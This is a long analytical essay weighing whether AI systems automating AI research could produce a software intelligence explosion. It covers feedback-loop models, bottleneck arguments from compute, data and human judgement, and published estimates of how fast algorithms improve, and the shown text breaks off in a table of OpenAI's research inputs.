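Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. Survey answers from AI researchers implied a speed-up of between 10 and 28 times. In a simple calculation, having 30 times as many researchers made progress 2.8 times as fast, and having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplied that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

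The workforce might grow by far more than they assume. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a working day's worth of research. If AI systems of expert ability need no more computing power to run than today's, that would be enough for 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

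Davidson and Houlden estimated the limits of software by comparing AI with the human brain. They guessed that AI systems at the start of the simulation would need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They also listed ways to improve on the brain, such as more and better data, and guessed that these could make learning between 10,000 and ten billion times more efficient still.

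The middle column of the next table gives the results. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to growing compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. The last column gives the odds if the initial speed-up stayed constant. These odds follow from the range for the initial speed-up, which implies, for example, a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold.

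| Outcome | Simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a whole year, the feedback loop barely changes the odds, because progress accelerates in some runs and slows down in others, and the effects roughly cancel out. The paper's best-known figure, a roughly 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year, therefore reflects the guess about the initial speed-up more than continued acceleration. The loop matters more for the fastest outcomes, doubling the chance of three years of progress in four months and accounting for every run with ten years of progress in that time.

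With the median values, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, and progress slows down from then on. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

### Guesses in mathematical form

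One reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs could justify. For instance, Davidson and Houlden guess that better learning algorithms could make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient than in the brain. The reader asked why the upper figure was not 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain it. In the reader's view, the equations and random draws make guesses look like evidence, and people in a hurry will remember the odds and forget the caveats.

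Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. He agreed that the limits of software were especially uncertain and that a wider range would be reasonable. But he argued that writing the assumptions down as numbers lets other people change them and see the effect. After another reader questioned the limits, he raised the most optimistic figure for how far software could surpass human learning from ten billion to ten million billion. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one rose by about ten percentage points.

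The paper calls the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warns of "garbage in, garbage out". That warning applies to the estimate of r, which starts from a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision. Five adjustments raise it to 4 and then lower it to 1.2. Each adjustment has a reason, but several are rough guesses, and without the last one the estimate would have been 1.7.

The objection is right about the 60% figure, which expresses two people's uncertainty. A single explosion, or the lack of one, could hardly show it to be wrong. The objection is less convincing as a case against modelling, because someone who argues only in words that an explosion is likely or unlikely is also guessing at the initial speed-up and at r, but without giving figures that others can check. The model also shows which guesses are most worth replacing with measurements, and in it the initial speed-up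 matters at least as much as r.

### Predictions before and after full automation

The condition that r must be above 1 applies only once AI does all of the research, because only then does labour grow in proportion to efficiency. As long as some of the work needs people, better algorithms cannot enlarge that part of the workforce. Today's rate of progress therefore can't show directly whether the loop will sustain itself. With partial automation, research could speed up a great deal even if r were 0.8, or very little even if r were 1.2.

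The position predicts that, before full automation, research will get faster as AI takes over more of it. In one version of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that AI at first makes software progress 10% faster, and that this boost grows over five years to the full initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. In this version, the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%, mainly because the simulation starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

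If AI systems came to do nearly all of the research at a company and algorithmic efficiency grew no faster than before, this would be evidence against a large initial speed-up. Believers could answer that the few remaining human tasks were holding back progress, but they would have to say which tasks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. They believe the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close. They want companies to report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve, so that outsiders could tell if an explosion had begun.

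After full automation, the prediction is much more specific. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling should come sooner than the last, at least for a while. A large jump in speed followed by doublings that took longer and longer would refute the claim that progress keeps accelerating, even if research were still several times as fast as it had been with human researchers.

The simulation's medians show how soon the difference would be visible. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would shorten this to about 11 days. If r then stayed at 1.2, the doubling time would fall to less than six days within five and a half months. If r stayed at 0.8, it would rise to about 20 days over the same period. Anyone with access to the company's records could tell the two cases apart, but even in the slower case, the company's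 software would by then be about 2,000 times better than when its last human researcher was replaced.

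## The view that bottlenecks would hold progress back

In the growth model behind the acceleration view, the only input to research is labour, and automation can multiply it. Real AI research also needs chips, data, human judgement and time. Sceptics argue that at least one of these would stay scarce and cap the speed of progress.

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, put forward an early model of this kind in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random importance and difficulty, and a line of researchers who each chose the best ones they could make with a career's worth of effort. The first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points on average, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet used this pattern in a model of a self-improving AI, which soon stagnated unless its resources grew exponentially.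 But he more or less assumed this result by making the value of each new discovery shrink by a constant factor, and he said he had no data behind his numbers.

Chollet returned to the subject in 2017 with *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks, so progress in practice is linear or levels off. Yudkowsky countered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the world economy has grown exponentially because people find ways round bottlenecks. But he accepted that bottlenecks slow progress, and thought that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast.

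### The burden of proof

Thorstad (2024) makes a fuller case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of the average human. This is stronger than the claim that AI will compress years of progress into months. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that believers expect to follow.

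Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. It is actually a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that claims of lasting, accelerating growth need unusually strong evidence, and he finds that two leading philosophical defences don't provide it.

Chalmers's defence relies on the premise that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Beyond restating this premise, his only support for it is that Alan Turing helped to create the computer and an average person would have created nothing of importance, though the difference in their abilities was relatively small. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that the proportion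 would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also concerns the ability to design machines, which is not the same as intelligence.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it, and argues that the difficulty could stay low. In Thorstad's view, three of Bostrom's five reasons describe plausible ways to improve an AI system, such as giving it more data or better hardware, but don't show that the improvement would last. The other two are that a single insight might produce superintelligence, and that an AI system might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad considers these restatements of the hope they are meant to support.

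Bostrom also offers a calculation in which AI becomes infinitely capable after 18 months. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But the research effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

These are good objections to Chalmers and Bostrom. They are weaker against later models, which include diminishing returns and estimate them from data. Even Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is possible, list four frictions that work against it: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a fixed amount of time.

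### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and the hardest to catch remain. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble because the source of the difficulty is the problems, not the researchers.

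Diminishing returns alone don't mean that progress will slow down once AI supplies the effort, as the chip industry shows. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, which makes r about 5, even though ideas were getting harder to find. Effort here includes equipment as well as researchers, so r for labour alone would be lower. A sceptic who relies on diminishing returns has to predict that r is below 1 for AI.

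Thorstad also argues that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This evidence depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invites proponents of the intelligence explosion to name a measure of performance that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now one. According to Chan and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.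 That doesn't refute Thorstad's wider case, since companies were also quickly adding chips and staff. The feedback loop depends on how much a gain on any scale adds to research.

### Compute and data

If automation creates a million new researchers but no new chips, most of them may end up waiting for experimental results. Thorstad gives two reasons to think chips will be hard to add quickly. New factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

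Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the objection into a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α describes how much compute matters compared with labour, and Forethought sets it at 0.5. A higher exponent ρ means that one input can more easily replace the other, because the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

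Suppose labour rises 100-fold and compute stays at 1. If substitution is easy, with ρ at 0.5, then L^ρ is the square root of 100, or 10. The bracket is 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and squaring this gives a speed of about 30. If substitution is hard, with ρ at −1, then L^ρ is 1/100. The bracket is 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, and the speed is 1/0.505, or just under 2.

The hard case is like a researcher who spends half of each day thinking and half waiting for the chips. Thinking a hundred times as fast saves almost half the day, which nearly doubles the researcher's output, but no amount of further thinking speed can do more than that. The same thing happens, with a higher ceiling, whenever ρ is negative:

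| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI based its argument on an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, progress on today's chips could never be more than about six times as fast, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were. Progress would also slow down again as ideas became harder to find. At the start, 1% more labour would make progress 0.5% faster. After a 100-fold increase in labour, another 1% would make it only 0.14% faster, so the feedback loop would have lost most of its strength.

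A low ceiling rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not necessarily a large speed-up. At six times today's speed, a company would make a year's progress every two months, at least for a while. So even if Thorstad is right that machines won't become thousands of times more intelligent than people, there could still be an intelligence explosion in the more modest sense.

Forethought doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The figures also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And if better algorithms halve the compute an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

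A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that these would stay scarce. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. It considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, so the difference matters much less early in an explosion than later on. Direct estimates for AI companies have not settled the question, since Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got diverging results from two versions of their model.

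How companies divide their chips between experiments and AI researchers would also be informative. Suppose AI systems can do all the research and need less and less compute to run. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a company should use a growing share of its chips for experiments, since extra researchers would add little. If labour is a good substitute, it should use a growing share to run AI researchers.

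Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. *Transformer*, a publication about AI, reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that some people expect such obstacles to stretch out an explosion that others think would take less than a year. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got round the shortage by having a model make many attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed. In biology, checking whether an attempt succeeded may take a slow and expensive experiment. If data is the bottleneck, AI should improve quickly where answers are easy to check and slowly elsewhere. Equally fast progress in both kinds of field would be evidence against a data bottleneck.

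### Work that resists automation

A process can't go faster than the steps that nobody can speed up. Computer designers call the formula for this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that AI can do and s is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, research overall goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that same 90% a thousand times as fast, research still goes only 9.9 times as fast. To make research 100 times as fast, AI would have to do at least 99% of the work. So once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters far more than further gains in its speed.

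In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to be very good at improving one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test. He expects the work that remains to be what the best human researchers do, which is to get many ideas to work together and use intuition about what will matter to users. He also thinks that adding more AI agents soon stops helping. One researcher can direct three or four of them with large gains, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also tend to have similar ideas because they are so similar to each other.

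AI systems might learn to direct other AI systems, but Lambert expects them to have the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an explosion is still possible if companies automate both software and hardware research quickly enough. How much this friction slows progress therefore depends on whether the human share of the work shrinks quickly or stops shrinking. If human judgement is the bottleneck, companies with plenty of cheap AI labour should compete harder for the best researchers. If they let those researchers go and progress still speeds up, human judgement was not the bottleneck.

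### Steps that take a fixed time

Some work takes time however many researchers there are. Training a leading AI system, for example, can take three months or more. If each new system takes nine months of research and three months of training, making the research ten times as fast cuts the total from 12 months to 3.9. Even instant research would cut it only to three months, so new systems could appear at most four times as often.

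Ord's argument about generation time implies that a three-month training run rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't limit how much better each new system is. If each system brought as much progress as three years do now, the four trained in a year would bring 12 years of progress.

Companies may also be able to avoid the wait by continuing to improve a system after its main training run, or by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the run. An algorithm that needs a quarter of the compute could reach the same level in about three weeks instead of 12. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. If training time is a bottleneck, the gap between generations should stop shrinking once it is about as long as a training run. If systems kept getting better while their training runs kept getting shorter, that would be evidence against the bottleneck.

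### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research much earlier than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until some part of the work that AI can't improve holds it back.

Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half for each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. When AI doubles the efficiency of that process, the total falls to 75. A second doubling brings it to 62.5 and a third to about 56. These steps raise overall efficiency by 33%, 20% and 11%, and no amount of progress on the same process can bring the total below 50. If AI then learns to improve the other process as well, overall efficiency starts to rise quickly again.

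A spurt can also end because the improved part reaches its own limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of model.

At first a spurt looks just like the start of an explosion. Lambert makes a similar point about S-shaped curves, or sigmoids: "The bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential." A company could tell the difference by measuring each part of the work separately. In the example, the process that AI improves accounts for 50% of the cost at the start, then 33%, 20% and 11%. If that share keeps shrinking and nothing else gets more efficient, the spurt is nearly over. Neither a few fast months nor a pause is enough to show whether the loop can sustain itself.

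### What would count against the sceptics

Thorstad writes that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth and that some bottlenecks are likely to remain. Believers can agree with this, since their own models have r fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. But no acceleration, however large, could refute a sceptic who doesn't say which input will run short, or how fast progress can go before it does. The prediction that a bottleneck will appear is then as hard to refute as the prediction that there will some day be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad mainly wants to show that believers haven't made their case, which is a reasonable aim, but he doesn't say how much acceleration would change his mind.

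Sceptics also cannot count every delay as evidence for their view. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that faster progress in AI models is different from faster change in society. For example, a hospital taking ten years to adopt AI is only weak evidence about the speed of AI research.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert said he did not expect *AI 2027* to come true. That 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others describes automated research rapidly producing superhuman AI, and it gives dates, so his prediction is easy to check. He also predicts that AI won't replace top AI researchers any time soon, and that progress over the next few years will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He would have to name a scale to make the last prediction testable, because the same progress can be linear in one unit and exponential in another.

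Chollet's 2012 model gives a clearer test. If automated research kept up its pace for years on a fixed stock of chips, the model would be wrong.

Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing is the easiest to turn into a number. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights on labour and compute, progress on a fixed stock of chips can speed up at most about sixfold, so a tenfold speed-up would refute the argument. But lowering compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the limit to about 20, and a tenfold speed-up would no longer refute the argument. A sceptic who wants to use this argument therefore has to state both ρ and the weight before the result is known.

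## How fast algorithms improve

Believers and sceptics disagree about how automated research would affect the pace of algorithmic progress. Neither side can detect a change without knowing the current pace. Published estimates range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. Some of that spread is error, but much of it arises because researchers have used the same name for different measurements.

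### From scores to efficiency

The simplest method is to fix a performance target and track how much compute is needed to reach it over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition model of 2012, as the target. By 2019, a model could reach the same accuracy with 44 times less training compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

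For language models, researchers usually collect published results and fit a formula that links a model's score to its training compute and its date. Here is an invented example:

score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(compute) + 5 × (years since 2024)

Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a year of better methods adds 5. If a model trained with 10 units of compute in 2024 scores 50, one trained with the same compute a year later scores 55. Reaching 55 with the 2024 methods would have taken 10^1.5 units, or about 32, so algorithmic efficiency has risen about 3.2-fold in a year.

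Companies improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. Suppose each year's models used ten times the compute of the last year's and scored 15 points more. The formula above would fit perfectly, but so would one in which tenfold compute adds 5 points and each year's better methods add 10. Under that second formula, the yearly gain from better methods would be 10^(10/5), or 100-fold. We can tell which formula is right only from models that break the pattern, such as small ones trained with new methods.

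### The main estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula of this kind to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. They looked only at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to make such predictions. In simplified notation, their formula is:

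loss = P / (N × a^t)^x + Q / (D × b^t)^y

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text and t is the date in years. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Better methods have the same effect as multiplying N by a and D by b each year. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows by a factor of a × b each year.

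By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. Ho and colleagues also fitted separate rates before and after various dates and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they could easily have missed a smaller one with the data they had.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon instead of loss. Their estimate therefore includes some gains from post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They first compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A 1% increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 0.45%.

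A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which at that elasticity requires about 14 times the effective compute. If training compute grew fourfold, better algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. These are round numbers, but Whitfill and colleagues also estimate about 3.5. Their result depends heavily on two model families, and the effect of compute appeared to weaken somewhat for the largest models.

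Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, has since moved to a higher figure. After reviewing the available estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all of training, though he admits that this number could easily change. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, who as head of Anthropic can see a leading company's own records, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

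The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several scores, it tracks the least compute with which any model has reached that score and fits a line to the record-setting models. Each line includes few models, so one pair can distort it. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound to a 244 million-fold gain over a year. The weighted average of the lines is 60-fold per year, but the median is 16-fold.

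Cunningham and colleagues write that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is about 2.5-fold a year. This is a useful check because the target stays the same, but it measures algorithms alone only if the hardware also stays the same. They also note that a fuller account would include practical abilities.

| Estimate | What it covers | Measure | Gain per year | Range |
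|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pretraining | GPT-2's loss | 2.5 times | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | Loss | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, after a data update |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training | Time horizon | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training | Review of estimates | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Mostly pretraining | Benchmark index | 16 or 60 times | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

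If efficiency has been tripling every year and the pace doubles, efficiency will grow ninefold a year. Every range in the table includes both three and nine, so these estimates can't show whether AI has begun to speed up research on algorithms, even if the effect is large.

### Why they disagree

An estimate for pretraining excludes later gains, including those from post-training. Post-training produces reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests, although such models also cost more to run.

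Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on what is measured. Companies can train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it much better at other work, which inflates estimates that use benchmarks. Other estimates measure the cost of running a model rather than training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to algorithms. This matches Ho and colleagues' figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two numbers describe different things and agree by coincidence.

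Some gains help a company catch up but not move ahead. In distillation, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and copying a teacher does not by itself produce a better model. A feedback loop needs gains that improve the best models, so estimates of catch-up progress probably overstate how fast the loop would run.

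Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and evaluated the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, a recent open model, made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both changes together produced a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

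Their models were small, and small models benefit most from carefully chosen text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Most of the collections were also selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better that selection can get. But the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could find many such improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results.

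Finally, companies now publish little about the compute they use, so estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. Public figures for post-training are even scarcer. In the calculation with round numbers above, if training compute grew threefold a year rather than fourfold, the yearly improvement attributed to algorithms would rise from 3.5-fold to 4.7-fold. The 2024 study also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

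### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better algorithm multiplies the effect of compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablation experiments, replacing one part of a modern system with an older version and measuring how much more compute the system then needed. They used a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

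| Newer method | What it changes | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW instead of SGD | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.87 times |
| Normalising before each step instead of after | Where the model rescales its internal signals | 1.87 times |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model keeps track of word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that its artificial neurons apply | 1.17 times |
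| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | How the model rescales its signals | 1.09 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of each adjustment changes during training | under 1.05 times |

Even these modest figures overstate the total. Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt an early transformer by reversing four improvements at once. The modern version was only 1.3 times as efficient as the rebuilt one, though multiplying the separate gains had given 3.4. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

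They then compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, by training both at a range of sizes. Some loss is unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly. With ten times the compute, the avoidable part fell by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the modern transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, from about 6-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The early and modern transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at nearly the same rate.

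A second gain that depends on scale came from changing how companies divide compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 divided it more evenly. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the newer rule made training 3.7 times as efficient at the largest scale of 2023. Beyond that scale, the advantage grows about tenfold with each hundredfold increase in compute.

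For small training runs, they measured a total gain of 7.9-fold over the LSTM. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and a design called mixture of experts raises this to 76-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. At the largest scale of 2023, the transformer contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Including the same estimates for data and tokens, which this total leaves out, would raise the rate to about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

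Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on which design is the baseline. Suppose companies keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer on more and more chips, and nobody invents anything. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year if the baseline is the LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale. It doesn't grow at all if the baseline is an ordinary transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues assume is half as efficient as the mixture-of-experts design at every scale. A steady trend in efficiency can therefore result from one old invention and a growing supply of chips.

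The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the training runs of 2023 used more than 10²², so the result depends on what Ho calls "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. But the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the progress in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried, so the finding that scale matters is much better supported than the exact rates.

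### What this means for a loop with fixed chips

A company with a fixed stock of chips could make its largest training runs longer, but it could not keep multiplying their size as it has in the past. If past gains in efficiency came largely from growing scale, the loop would be much weaker. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes seven and a half years if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, and 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold.

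Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using larger, earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if training scale grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding scale constant therefore lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to 13. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer.

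Growing scale may help researchers find good algorithms as well as benefit from them. A method that helps only in large training runs looks unimpressive in a small experiment, so a million automated researchers limited to small experiments might discard it. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which uses rates of software progress to infer r, notes that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

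AI researchers could get round this bottleneck by looking for methods that work well at the scale they already have. Ho thinks these are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more, but he can't rule out that much better researchers would succeed. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale. Ho notes that AI systems improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. This is evidence against the strongest form of the bottleneck, in which progress stops when training runs stop growing.

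Forethought adds that past progress may overstate or understate future progress. If each increase in scale makes new algorithms useful, a company that stopped buying chips after a very large expansion might still have many of them left to discover. The low rate at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of how many there would be at a billion times that scale.

Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before studying the question, but he still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within one year. The argument from scale can also be tested. If a company's largest training runs stopped growing for two years and its algorithmic efficiency kept rising as fast as before, with no increase in research effort, growing scale could not have been the main source of its progress.

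### Data that would narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of their models since 2024, including the part used for post-training. These figures would remove much of the guesswork from estimates that cover all of training. They would not separate gains due to algorithms from gains due to data, or small-scale gains from large-scale ones, because new models usually change all of these at once.

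A company could separate the effects of methods, data and scale by training models with its 2024 methods and its current ones, on its old data and its new data, at three or four sizes. If the newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every size, their benefit doesn't depend on scale. If the saving grows with size, the company can measure how much of its recent progress it could have made with a fixed stock of chips. Repeating the comparison every six months at the same sizes would show whether that progress was speeding up as AI took over more of the research.

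Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia chips of a type introduced in 2017. A leading AI company could repeat them at a thousand times the scale for a small fraction of its research budget, and would no longer have to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

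## Whether research effort pays off fast enough

AI companies have tripled algorithmic efficiency every year, but this is less remarkable than it would be if they hadn't also been adding researchers and chips very quickly. The returns to research effort, r, measure progress relative to the effort behind it. Once AI does all the research, progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1.

### Progress divided by effort

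When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is one rate divided by the other:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Extra research effort speeds up progress, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. If the pace of progress is steady, the two effects cancel, and the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β from the growth model.

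Effort includes both people and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues combine them by averaging their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of research spending. The weights assume that a sensible company gets about the same benefit from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of compute. Ho and Whitfill give the necessary figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025):

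| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2.3 times | 1.2 | 33% |
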